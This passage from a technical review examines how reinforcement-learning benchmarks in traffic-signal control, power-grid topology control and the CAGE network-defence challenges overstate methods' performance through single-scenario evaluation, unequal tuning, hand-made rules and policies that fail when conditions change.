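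At every intersection, Jayawardana and colleagues trained a separate model with each learned method, which makes 656 models for the four methods. They measured average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned but reasonable fixed-time plan. A score of 1 means as much delay as under that plan, and lower is better. The overall score of a method R is

score(R) = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the method's relative delay at intersection i and pᵢ is the weight of that intersection, with all weights adding up to 1. The generalised domains of Whiteson and colleagues average over a distribution of problems in the same way, but here the distribution comes from a real city.

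An example with three types of intersection and invented numbers shows how the score can overturn a ranking:

| Type of intersection | Weight | Learned controller | Tuned fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown crossing | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Suburban main road | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Crossing with short lanes | 0.3 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| Weighted score | | 1.55 | 0.91 |

A benchmark with only the downtown crossing would rank the learned controller first, but the learned controller loses clearly over the whole city. The ranking depends as much on the weights as on the scores. In a city with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the learned controller would win, 0.91 to 0.95.

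In the experiment, IPPO's score rose from the "reported" 0.84 to about 1.7 over the whole family of intersections. It had looked strong, but it ranked last of the six methods, with about 70% more delay than the untuned plan. The tuned fixed-time plan and max pressure both beat all four learned controllers. The learned controllers' results varied considerably between intersections, while results for the other two varied less.

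IPPO could have averaged 1.7 without doing badly at most intersections. If it had scored 0.84 at intersections with 90% of the weight and about 9.4 at the rest, the average would still be 1.7. This matters to a city, which could install the learned controller only where it works. For this reason, Jayawardana and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores alongside the average.

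The poor scores fit the pattern of method overfitting. Policy overfitting cannot explain them, because every policy ran at the intersection where it had trained. Difficult roads can't fully explain them either, because the score is relative to another controller on the same roads and two methods did much better there.

Ault and Sharon took IPPO's settings from a software library's defaults for Atari video games, and these happened to suit the intersection used for its reported score. The score is therefore not evidence that anyone deliberately fitted IPPO to that intersection.

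### Cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah

Jayawardana and colleagues found similar changes in three standard exercises for learning algorithms. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In pendulum, it swings a weight upright, and in half-cheetah, it makes a simulated two-legged robot run. Researchers normally use one default version of each, but Jayawardana and colleagues varied physical quantities such as mass, length, gravity and friction. They trained each algorithm separately on every variant and counted all variants equally.

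| Task | Variants | Ranking on the default version | Ranking over all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | four-way tie | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and ARS, SAC and TD3 are other common learning algorithms. All four algorithms had a perfect score on the default cartpole. Of the variants in the family, PPO solved 61% optimally and TRPO 56%, while about 17% were solved by none of the four. Some of these may be impossible, since the family includes every combination of the chosen values, however extreme. That would lower every algorithm's score but would not explain the differences between algorithms.

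Even with several tasks, the ranking still depended on which variants were chosen. In the appendix, Jayawardana and colleagues compared algorithms on every combination of one pendulum, one half-cheetah and one Mountain Car variant. SAC came first in 43% of the combinations, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%.

They suggest that a hand-crafted reward function could cause some of the failures. The default pendulum reward penalises strong torque, and its designers may have weighted this penalty to suit a pendulum of one particular mass. A heavier pendulum needs more torque, so the same penalty may discourage the agent from swinging it up at all. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward.

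### How fair the comparison is

The jump from 0.84 to 1.7 depends partly on the intersection chosen for the first score. Jayawardana and colleagues got the "reported" scores by rerunning the methods at RESCO's single Ingolstadt intersection, where IPPO had been the best learned method. If they had used the single Cologne intersection, IPPO would already have looked like the worst. Ault and Sharon had also published results for six tasks and described IPPO as unstable, so a careful reader would not have expected it to win everywhere. The experiment shows convincingly that results from one intersection can mislead, but it does not show that RESCO's results as a whole implied a score of 0.84.

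Unequal tuning is a more serious problem for the claim that conventional control is better. Jayawardana and colleagues tuned the fixed-time plan, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, but left tuning the learned methods outside the scope of their study. A learned controller with settings chosen for each intersection might have done much better, but trying 100 configurations at all 164 intersections would take 16,400 training runs for each method. Max pressure has far less to tune and still won, so unequal tuning probably isn't the only reason for the result. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading their figures as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

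Simple controllers also depend on their settings. In *LightSim*, a DQN agent averaged a reward of −5.2 per step at one intersection, compared with −13.9 for a fixed-time plan and −24.6 for max pressure with a minimum green time of five seconds. Such a short minimum probably wastes time on frequent yellow lights. On a simulated main road with several intersections, max pressure ranked first among the controllers the study ran in both *LightSim* and SUMO. A benchmark that used only the first scenario and setting would have made max pressure look like a very weak baseline.

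Evaluating a method on a large family of intersections takes many training runs, even without tuning. To reduce the number, Jayawardana and colleagues tried grouping similar intersections, training only at the one closest to the centre of each group and giving it the group's total weight. This was generally more reliable than choosing intersections at random, and it gave reasonably accurate scores when they used half of the intersections, which still requires 82 training runs per method.

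The result also holds only for the chosen weights. Traffic engineers in New York would need different weights from engineers in Salt Lake City. When Jayawardana and colleagues assigned random weights to the cartpole variants, PPO came first under one set and last under another.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar roads and traffic

Most newer studies test whether one trained policy can handle many conditions, so they test for policy overfitting. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection of intersections, with 16,334 from ten US cities and about a million traffic scenarios. Its agents control some of the vehicles instead of the signals, adjusting their speed to reduce emissions. Any benefit counts as zero if fewer vehicles get through the intersection.

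Four learning algorithms, each controlling a third of the vehicles, often failed to improve on a model of human driving, even when they trained and tested in the same city, either Salt Lake City or Atlanta. They had not learned a policy for the whole family of scenarios, and unfamiliar conditions can't explain much of that failure. Two of them also did poorly on new combinations of familiar features and when moved from Salt Lake City to Atlanta.

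In *CROSS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three learned signal controllers on artificial road networks and tested them without retraining on five datasets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. Their own controller, also called CROSS, contains several small networks and selects the ones that suit the current traffic pattern. The table gives average queue lengths in vehicles for the hardest training network and two of the five test datasets.

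| Controller | Artificial grid (used in training) | Jinan, first dataset | Hangzhou, first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Unicorn | 1.27 | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| GESA | 6.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Max pressure | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Fixed-time plan | 2.70 | 2.02 | 0.95 |

Max pressure had the shortest queues in all five Chinese scenarios but did worse than the fixed-time plan on the artificial grid. Unicorn came second on that grid but had longer queues than the fixed-time plan on the first Jinan dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the learned controllers' worse results to the change in conditions, and they describe max pressure as naturally robust.

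The type of traffic also changed. Arrivals peaked at six times their average on the artificial grid but at only 1.3 times their average in the first Jinan dataset, and steady traffic may suit max pressure. Retraining the learned controllers in Jinan would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The best recent evidence for learned control comes from a single, hypothetical intersection. Kwesiga and colleagues gave their PPO agent realistic phase rules and compared it with actuated control, the usual method, which extends or ends green lights based on detected vehicles. They optimised the actuated control separately for each traffic pattern. On a pattern used in training, the agent reduced delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel.

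An agent trained on only one traffic pattern did worse than actuated control for some major movements when the traffic changed greatly. Another agent, trained on three patterns, still beat actuated control on most movements and did only slightly worse than the first agent on the pattern they had both trained on. This suggests that varied training can overcome policy overfitting at one intersection, but not that the same method would work at 164.

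*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and uses a large pretrained model to correct its decisions based on camera images and traffic rules. This reduced waiting times for emergency vehicles, which were absent from the policy's training, by up to 88.7% compared with the policy alone.

Some researchers still optimise for individual networks. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) uses automated search to design reward functions for four road networks and scores each reward function by the lowest average delay in any of 40 training episodes. Fitting a reward to one network makes sense for a city that owns that network, but scoring by the best episode also favours lucky or unstable training, as MPLight's results in Ingolstadt showed five years earlier.

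In *Sim2Signal*, the broadest recent test of signal controllers, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulation and ran them in another with one change. They tested 33 changes to sensors, signal timing, driving behaviour and objectives, on ten road networks. All four kinds of change reduced performance. Delays before the agent's commands took effect reduced it most, but methods that predicted the traffic at the moment a command would take effect recovered most of the loss.

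Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies, each only against the kind of change it was meant for. None of the remedies for changes in sensors, driving behaviour or objectives improved results on every network, and a remedy that helped on one network could worsen results on another. The heatmap of individual results rests on single runs, so small differences mean little. Losses were generally largest on congested networks and by far the smallest at the single Ingolstadt intersection, which they had adapted from RESCO, so a team that tested only there would have concluded that changed conditions hardly matter.

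## Power grids: expert rules and shortened action lists in competition winners

Secret test scenarios in a competition make it harder to fit a method to the exact cases that decide the ranking. In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched a series of such competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, to find out whether reinforcement learning could help its control room operators. The best entries mostly kept their scores on new weeks of supply and demand. But they relied heavily on hand-made rules and on lists of actions that fit only one grid, and programs without learning sometimes did almost as well.

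### What an agent may change

A transmission grid carries electricity from power stations to towns over high-voltage lines, which meet at substations. Every line overheats if it carries more than its thermal limit. In the competition simulator, a line that stays overloaded for a few five-minute steps disconnects automatically. Its power then flows over the remaining lines, which may overload in turn until part of the grid loses power.

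Operators usually relieve a crowded line by paying some power stations to produce less and others more. They can also change the grid's connections at almost no cost, by switching a line on or off or by splitting a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are conductors that link its lines, generators and consumers. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar turns the substation into two separate nodes, which changes the routes the power takes.

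As Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, agents in the main 2020 competition could change the grid's connections and its generators' output. Each agent ran the grid for a simulated week, or 2,016 steps. At every step it observed the whole grid and could simulate an action before taking it, but it could not look up future demand or line failures. If any consumers lost power, this counted as a blackout and the week ended early.

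The organisers converted the cost of each week, including any blackout, to a common scale. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for reducing energy losses, and no agent earned any of them. The final score was the average over 24 hidden weeks, two from each month.

The competition had two tracks. The robustness track used a grid of 36 substations and an opponent program that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track had no opponent, but its grid had 118 substations and a share of renewable energy that varied from week to week.

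### From 70,000 actions to at most 1,000

Most of the possible actions are ways of splitting a substation. In a survey of the field, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for their number. If a substation connects n elements, of which k are generators, consumers or batteries and the rest are lines, it has

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵏ − 1)

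useful configurations. Each element can go on either busbar, and swapping the two busbars changes nothing, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ options. The second term removes those that would leave generators, consumers or batteries on a busbar without any line.

A substation with four lines, one generator and one consumer has 32 − 3 = 29 configurations, while one with ten lines and six other elements has 32,768 − 63 = 32,705. A few large substations can therefore account for most of a grid's actions. The 14-substation grid of the first competition has 178 actions in its current version, the 36-substation grid has 66,810, and the 118-substation grid has about 72,000.

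A learning agent would need a very long time to try so many actions often enough, so every leading team in 2020 cut the list to at most 1,000. The Huawei team, which came second in the robustness track, selected its actions using a simple program that simulated every possible action whenever the grid was in danger and took the best one. The team ran this program through many scenarios, counted which actions it took and kept the 208 most useful, or 0.3% of the total. This method can discard an action that helps only in combination with another.

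The agents then followed much the same routine during the competition:

1. If no line is close to its limit, do nothing.
2. If a line is disconnected and its waiting time is over, reconnect it.
3. If the grid is safe, return split substations to their original configuration where possible.
4. Otherwise, let the neural network propose several actions from the short list, simulate each one and take the action that leaves the lines least loaded.

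The network contributes only to the fourth step, and even there simulation determines the final choice of action. All ten of the best agents on each track simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues remark that the teams did not entirely trust decisions from learning alone.

The team from the Chinese company Baidu, which won both tracks, started with a network of a few million weights and improved it with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the weights and favours those that raise the score. This added about 10 points in the last week of the competition. Huawei's team first trained a network to imitate its search program and then improved the network with PPO. The search program alone scored 40 to 45, the imitation scored 40 and the final agent scored close to 50. Reinforcement learning therefore added roughly 5 to 10 points to the score of the search program,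 which had also supplied the list of actions and the examples to imitate.

### An expert system in second place

The runner-up in the adaptability track was an expert system, a program of fixed rules with no learning, that simulated an ordered list of 200 suitable actions. It scored 49.32, compared with 51.06 for Baidu's learned agent. Completing a week earns 80 points more for that week than matching an agent that does nothing, which adds 3.3 points to the average over 24 weeks. The 1.74-point gap between the two entries is about half that, too little to show that the learned agent was better.

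Learning had a clearer advantage in the robustness track. Baidu's agent scored 59.26, while the best expert system came fifth with 41.38. On one simulated December morning, the opponent disconnected a major line, and only Baidu's agent kept the grid running. It took 20 actions in four hours, including sequences of three to five that the organisers consider too complex for human operators to work out. The same agent later failed after an attack that the organisers think a human could probably have handled.

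Search without learning remained competitive in later years. In 2021 the second-placed team controlled its grid by simulating all of Huawei's 208 actions and choosing the best. In 2022 the agents in second and third place also used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve on the team's search. The 2022 and 2023 winners used learned policies, with lists of 2,000 and 1,516 actions respectively.

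The organisers of the 2022 competition also put rules first. In *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) gave participants an example agent that reconnects lines or does nothing if that improves matters, and uses its trained policy only if it doesn't. They explain that this works better than the policy alone because simple rules keep the grid running in most situations.

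### What the hidden weeks tested

Participants in 2020 could submit agents during a feedback phase and see their scores on one set of hidden weeks. They made more than 2,700 submissions, which gave them many chances to tune agents to those weeks. The organisers therefore computed the final ranking on a second set of weeks from the same distribution. The best teams kept their order and had similar scores, but one team that had won an earlier prize based on the feedback weeks lost 10 points.

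The adaptability track also tested agents at different shares of renewable energy. Participants had training data with shares from 10% to 30%, and the hidden weeks used 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. At the two lower shares, each week was completed by at least one agent. At the two higher shares, there were seven weeks in total that no agent completed.

The 27% level was within the training range, so unfamiliar conditions alone don't explain the failures. The organisers later judged that three of the seven weeks were impossible because they began with several lines overloaded. Most of the others were difficult but probably feasible, with too much renewable power flowing out of one part of the grid. Difficulty explains some of the failures, but there are too few weeks to tell how much going beyond 30% contributed.

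All the hidden weeks in a track used the same grid, so results on them could not show whether a method works on another one. Each action in a shortened list is an instruction such as "move these two lines at substation 16 to the second busbar", which cannot be carried out on a grid with different substations. A standard neural network also has one input for each measurement on its grid and one output for each action in its list, so the trained policy usually could not run on another grid. The winners of the 2021 competition appear to have reused Baidu's network and action list from the year before, which was possible because the organisers had kept the 36-substation grid.

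The organisers had also shaped the difficulty of the grid. The standard 14-substation test grid comes without thermal limits, so Marot, Donnot and colleagues had to choose them for the first competition, as *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes. They wanted overloads that were interesting but usually solvable. Two corridors connect the north and south of this grid, and if both are overloaded, no route is left for the power, so they set tight limits mainly on the western corridor. An agent that did nothing then had overloads about 3% of the time, and a set of fixed configurations chosen by experts solved 85% of them. Ten secret test scenarios decided the ranking, but all had the same bottleneck.

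The two tracks of 2020 give some indication of how well a method works when a team rebuilds it for another grid. The same teams finished first, third and fourth on both tracks. According to the organisers, some teams spent about two months on one track and then needed only two or three weeks to build a good agent for the other. These results are evidence against severe method overfitting, though the smaller grid is part of the larger one. Van der Sar and colleagues found no study that had transferred a learned policy to a different grid.

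A grid operator may not need such a transfer. RTE runs one national grid, and a list of actions for that grid is useful customisation in the sense of Whiteson and colleagues. However, a real grid gains lines and power stations over the years, and someone has to check after each change whether the list still contains the right actions.

Competitions also reduce the problem of weak baselines because, as Marot and colleagues argued after the first one, all experts tune their own methods in the same period. Many expert systems did well, perhaps partly because the people who built them believed in them.

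### Changing one component at a time

A leaderboard compares complete systems, so it does not show which component produced the score. Van der Sar and colleagues therefore built a PPO agent for the 14-substation grid and changed one design choice at a time. Their episodes lasted up to four weeks (8,064 steps). They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it on episodes not used for training.

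The original agent completed 78.6% of these episodes, while an agent that did nothing completed none. The original agent chose from 133 actions and became active only when a line carried more than 95% of its limit.

Raising this activation threshold from 95% to 99%, in both training and testing, increased the share of completed episodes to 92.6%. Almost all of the gain came without new learning, since agents trained at 95% completed 91.6% when van der Sar and colleagues changed only the test threshold. With a threshold of 80% in training and testing, agents completed 13.0%. Performance therefore depended heavily on one number outside the neural network. A low threshold probably hurts because the agent then rearranges a grid that would have been fine if left alone.

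Other results depended on the learning algorithm's settings. Van der Sar and colleagues repeated most of the tests with settings that made PPO explore more and go over each batch of experience 15 times instead of five. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed in tests without an opponent.

| Change to the original agent | Original PPO settings | Alternative PPO settings |
|---|---|---|
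| None | 78.6 | 70.8 |
| 178 actions | 74.6 | 89.0 |
| 73 actions | 53.6 | 86.6 |
| 9 actions | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Observes only the load on each line | 92.8 | 66.2 |
| Easier tasks at the start of training | 81.6 | 59.8 |
| Returns to the original connections when safe | 88.8 | 66.2 |
| Activation threshold of 99% | 92.6 | 86.2 |

A designer using the original settings would conclude that the agent should observe only line loads and choose from 133 actions, but with the alternative settings would keep the fuller observation and allow all 178 actions. Only the higher threshold brought a large improvement with both sets of settings. Advice about action lists and observations may therefore hold only for the settings used to test it, even on a single grid.

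Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the best choices in one agent, which completed 94.0% of episodes. It kept the 133 actions and made six changes to the original agent: observing only line loads, the higher threshold, a new reward function, easier tasks at the start of training, the rule for returning to the original connections and a rule for disconnecting overloaded lines. Tested separately, these changes had improved the original agent by 2.4 to 14.2 percentage points each, or 46.6 points in total. Combined, they added only 15.4 points, although the 100% ceiling limited the possible gain to 21.4.

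They also undid each change in turn while keeping the other five:

| Version of the combined agent | Episodes completed (%) |
|---|---|
| All six changes | 94.0 |
| Original observation | 97.8 |
| No easier tasks at the start | 97.2 |
| Original threshold of 95% | 96.3 |
| No rule for disconnecting lines | 95.4 |
| Original reward function | 92.6 |
| No return to the original connections | 91.2 |

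Undoing the threshold change raised the result slightly, even though the change had looked very valuable in the first experiment. The other changes had apparently made it unnecessary, perhaps because several of them prevent the same mistakes. With only five seeds, differences of two or three points could also be luck. Van der Sar and colleagues chose the components by their results on the same episodes they used for the final scores, so the combined agent's 94.0% may be a little too high.

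No version beat the greedy search, which completed every episode without a learned policy. Whenever the threshold is exceeded, it simulates all 133 actions and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum line load. Any study of this grid without an opponent therefore needs greedy search as a baseline, because a learned agent can do much better than doing nothing and still do worse than this short program.

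The learned agent is much faster, though, taking about 2 milliseconds per decision compared with 370 for the greedy search, which simulates 133 actions each time. At that rate, simulating all 66,810 actions of the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes, even if each simulation took no longer on the larger grid. Ten such decisions would use up the 30 minutes of computing time that the 2020 competition allowed, so greedy search also needs a shortened action list on large grids.

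### When an opponent cuts lines

When Van der Sar and colleagues repeated their experiments with an opponent that disconnects lines, no agent completed an episode. The table gives the average percentage of time steps each agent survived.

| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Greedy search | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO, trained without opponent | 87.3 | 4.7 |
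| PPO, trained with opponent | 57.9 | 5.7 |

Most of the drop in the third row must come from the difficulty of the task, rather than from the policy overfitting to a calm grid. Training with the opponent recovered just one of the 82.6 percentage points that the agent had lost. The greedy search, which has no trained policy to overfit, lost 91 points. Even a combined agent, with choices selected for this setting and five times as much training, survived only 8.6% of the steps.

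The organisers of the first competition left line failures out of the 14-substation grid because failures on such a small grid would usually make the task impossible. Van der Sar and colleagues cite a study in which disconnecting some lines made the grid almost inoperable, and they recommend a milder opponent for future tests.

The evidence of policy overfitting is better in the opposite direction. Agents trained with the opponent completed only 35.4% of episodes when it was absent, even though the task was then much easier. Agents trained without it, using the same PPO settings, completed 70.8%. This is probably because training episodes with the opponent lasted only a day or two on average, so the agents had little experience of keeping a grid stable for weeks.

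The best hand-crafted components also changed when the opponent was added. The list of nine actions, which came from an earlier study and favours robust configurations, had been by far the worst choice on the calm grid. With the opponent, it was the best for the greedy search and for both kinds of PPO agent. Its lead was small but consistent. For instance, agents trained with the opponent survived 6.9% of steps with this list instead of 5.7%. The rule for reconnecting lines made no noticeable difference without an opponent, because trained agents hardly ever used it. With the opponent, they used it three or four times per episode and it raised survival from 3.8% to 5.7%, so a team that tested only the calm grid could have deleted a useful rule.

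On the larger grid of the 2020 competition, training with an opponent seems to have helped more. Marot and colleagues compared agents from that competition with an agent from an earlier competition that used the same grid without an opponent. The older agent scored 58.21 without the opponent and 19.10 with it, a loss of 67%. The three best agents from the later competition, which had trained with the opponent, lost between 14% and 39%. They also scored higher than the older agent when the opponent was absent.

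Even here, much of the older agent's loss may be due to greater difficulty. The score of a baseline that reconnects lines and learns nothing fell from 25.75 to 10.76, a loss of 58%. The agents also came from different teams and differed in more than their training conditions, so retraining the older agent with the opponent would have given a fairer comparison.

### A tree-search agent from 2026

The 2022 competition winner adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) presented an improved version for the 14-substation grid. Before it acts, the agent runs up to 250 simulations to look several decisions ahead, so it can find actions that help only in combination, which greedy search can miss.

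Their best agent survived 98.43% of the time steps, compared with 91.80% for the combined PPO agent of van der Sar and colleagues in the same tests. Each figure is the average, over four runs, of the best result each run reached at any point in training. The tree-search agent needed about 40 million training steps, while PPO needed about 100,000.

The agent has a new search but still follows many of its predecessors' rules. It becomes active only when a line reaches 98% of its limit, reconnects lines automatically and returns to the original connections when no line carries more than 75% of its limit. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient for this task. They tested several values for the 75% threshold but report no run of the tree-search agent without the rules, so it is unclear how much of its success depends on the rules.

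They did test inherited reward functions. With the reward function of the 2022 winner, which penalises heavily loaded and disconnected lines, the agent survived 92.83% of the steps. A much simpler reward of 1 for every step survived raised this to 98.43%. The third-placed team of 2020 had designed a reward for the larger grids, a weighted sum of four terms with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3, which helped it win a prize with a different learning algorithm. With that reward, the agent survived only 56% of the steps.

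Shortening the action list did not help either. The agent learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions, the longest list tested, and did worse with 142 or 82. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the shorter lists leave out unusual configurations that the grid needs in an emergency, but they still expect larger grids to require stricter limits on the number of actions.

Their comparison includes several learned agents and one that does nothing, but no greedy search. In experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, greedy search survived every step on a 14-substation grid. The two set-ups differed, as an agent that did nothing survived 20.9% of the steps in the earlier study and 10.5% in the later one. The result of 98.43% shows that tree search outperformed PPO, but without a greedy baseline in the same set-up, it doesn't show whether looking several decisions ahead is any better than looking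 one ahead on this grid.

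## Network defence: agents trained against known attackers on a known network

In CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in defending a simulated computer network, entrants knew the network and could train against the same attackers that would decide the ranking. This gave them more advance knowledge than entrants in the power grid competitions, who knew the grid but not the test weeks. Leading teams built this knowledge into their systems, and when researchers later swapped a few machines, one leading agent's losses roughly tripled. A newer challenge removes part of the problem by using a different network for every episode, but an audit from November 2026 found that its scores also depend on quirks of the simulator.

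### Thirteen machines and three attackers

TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run the CAGE Challenges since August 2021. The challenges are meant to encourage research on programs that defend a network without waiting for a human analyst.

The second challenge ran from April to July 2022. Its organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, describe it in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The agent defends a factory's network, which is divided into three subnets. One contains ordinary users' computers and another contains the servers that support them. The third contains three computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to keep running. The attacker controls one user machine from the start, and the defender cannot remove the attacker from that machine.

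At every step the defender can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or apply one of eleven operations to one of the 13 machines, which makes 2 + 11 × 13 = 145 possible actions. These operations include analysing a machine, removing malicious software, restoring the machine to a clean state and setting up decoys that waste the attacker's time. Removal fails once the attacker has full control of a machine. Restoring the machine still works then, but it interrupts the machine's service.

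The reward for each step is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

where h is the number of user machines under the attacker's full control and s the number of servers. The value of r is 1 if the defender uses Restore, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server; otherwise they are 0. The "− 1" leaves out the machine that the attacker holds from the start. One Restore costs as much as leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten steps. The best possible total is zero, so scores closer to zero are better.

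The three scripted attackers were B-line, which has prior knowledge of the network and heads straight for the operational server; Meander, which has to explore one subnet after another; and Sleep, which does nothing. The organisers ran every entry against each attacker for 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes per combination, and added up the nine average scores. Almost every agent scored a perfect zero against Sleep, so the results against B-line and Meander decided the ranking.

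### A policy for each attacker

The winners of the first challenge, which used a similar network, had already shown the value of knowing the attackers. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2022) describe training one PPO policy against B-line and another against Meander, then training a controller to pick one of the two at every step. The table shows average scores.

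| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Policy trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller chooses between them | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random choice between them | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each specialist did badly against the attacker it had not trained with, but the controller did about as well as a system that was always given the attacker's identity. Foley and colleagues present this design as a general way to turn specialists into a more widely applicable defence. The defence extends to every attacker for which the designers have trained a specialist, but the controller has no suitable policy for any other attacker.

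In the second challenge, four of the top five entries combined specialists in this way. The winning team, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57 with a hand-written rule that decides which specialist should act. A team from Apple came second with −57.14, using a different design described in *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022). They trained PPO policies with various settings and mixtures of the two attackers, grouped them into ensembles, and let them vote on each action. The second-placed entry combined the votes of five ensembles, with 37 policies in all, counting repeats. The team's best single policy, a PPO agent trained on the two attackers in sequence, scored −69.91 and came eighth. Another single PPO agent, with settings chosen by an automated search, scored −73.44 and came tenth.

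The organisers' baseline PPO agent scored −95.47, and a simple rule that only restores machines scored −823.89. All the leading entries therefore did far better than the simple rule, and their extra components brought a sizeable gain over ordinary PPO.

According to Kiely and colleagues, a single policy trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while one trained against all of them doesn't match the specialists. A selector avoids this trade-off as long as the test uses the same attackers as training, as this challenge did.

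An agent could score well while taking many useless actions. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran the winning agent and recorded the state of every machine. About 56% of its actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where the action could work, which is fewer than one Remove in 200. The reward function does not penalise a useless Remove, so the agent had little reason to avoid it. Most Restores by the winner and another leading agent were on machines where a Remove would have been enough and carried no penalty.

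### One position for each machine

The agent in the first challenge received 52 bits at every step, four for each of the 13 machines. Each machine's bits were always in the same positions. The second challenge used the same kind of list, and each of the 145 actions also had a fixed position in the output.

A neural network has separate weights for each position in such a list, so it can learn facts about individual machines without learning anything general about servers or user computers. Suppose a decoy works only on machine 7 because of its operating system. The network can learn to choose that decoy whenever the bits for machine 7 indicate trouble. If machines 7 and 8 then swap places, it will set up the decoy on the wrong one. If the operator adds a fourteenth machine, the input grows to 56 bits and the output to 156 actions, and the old network cannot run.

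Wolk and colleagues tested the first kind of problem by changing the network after training. In one version, they swapped the names, operating systems and places in the attacker's route of four user machines. In another, they swapped the names and operating systems of two servers. Apart from the names, both networks were the same as the original, so an agent trained on either should do as well as before. A third version added connections between the user machines and two servers, which gave the attacker more routes. The table shows the total score and competition place of each of the team's six entries.

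| Entry | Place | Original network | Users swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles | 2 | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble of seven | 6 | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| PPO, trained on attackers in sequence | 8 | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| PPO with learned action embedding | 9 | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | 10 | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
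| PPO, action chosen before target | 14 | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

When the user machines were swapped, the tenth-placed agent led by a wide margin and the second-placed agent lost almost three times as much as before. The second-placed agent's published total of −166.2 may be a misprint, since its six component scores add up to −140.9, but either figure puts it far behind the tuned PPO agent.

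This is a clear case of policy overfitting, because swapping the names did not make the network harder to defend. Two baselines that don't learn, one that only restores machines and one that does nothing, scored within a few percent of their original results after the swap. It isn't evidence of method overfitting, since every training recipe should work again after retraining on the renamed network.

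However, the tuned PPO agent was not robust in general. When the servers swapped places, its losses more than doubled, and the agent that had come eighth was now the best. Wolk and colleagues suggest that the way the tuned agent explored during training may have led it to a policy that happened to cope with the first swap. They attribute the large losses after the server swap to the decoys, many of which no longer suited the machines where the agents placed them.

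### An unfamiliar attacker

Wolk and colleagues also changed the attacker but kept the original network. The original Meander does not return to machines it has already compromised, even if the defender has since cleaned them. The new version can return to them, but it also wastes turns on machines it still controls. The table compares average scores over 100 steps.

| Defender | Original Meander | Changed Meander |
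|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Ensemble of seven | −19.8 | −26.3 |
| PPO, trained on attackers in sequence | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| PPO with learned action embedding | −24.3 | −27.0 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| PPO, action chosen before target | −57.9 | −42.1 |
| Restores only | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Random actions | −566.4 | −428.2 |
| Does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |

All three simple baselines did better against the changed attacker, which suggests it was less dangerous, but five of the six learned agents did worse. The tuned PPO agent had the largest percentage loss, although it had coped best with swapped user machines.

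Policy overfitting is the most natural explanation, but this test gives less clear evidence of it than the one with swapped names. An attacker that returns to cleaned machines may trouble a defender that cleans them quickly without affecting one that never cleans any. The rule that restores machines does clean them and still did better against the new attacker, but it is a much weaker defender than the learned agents. Training a new agent against the changed attacker would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable.

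The losses also look less serious in absolute terms. They were about seven points or less for most of the learned agents, and all six still scored far better than the baselines. Even after the server swap, the worst of the six lost less than a third as much as the rule that only restores machines. A company choosing between these options would still choose a learned agent.

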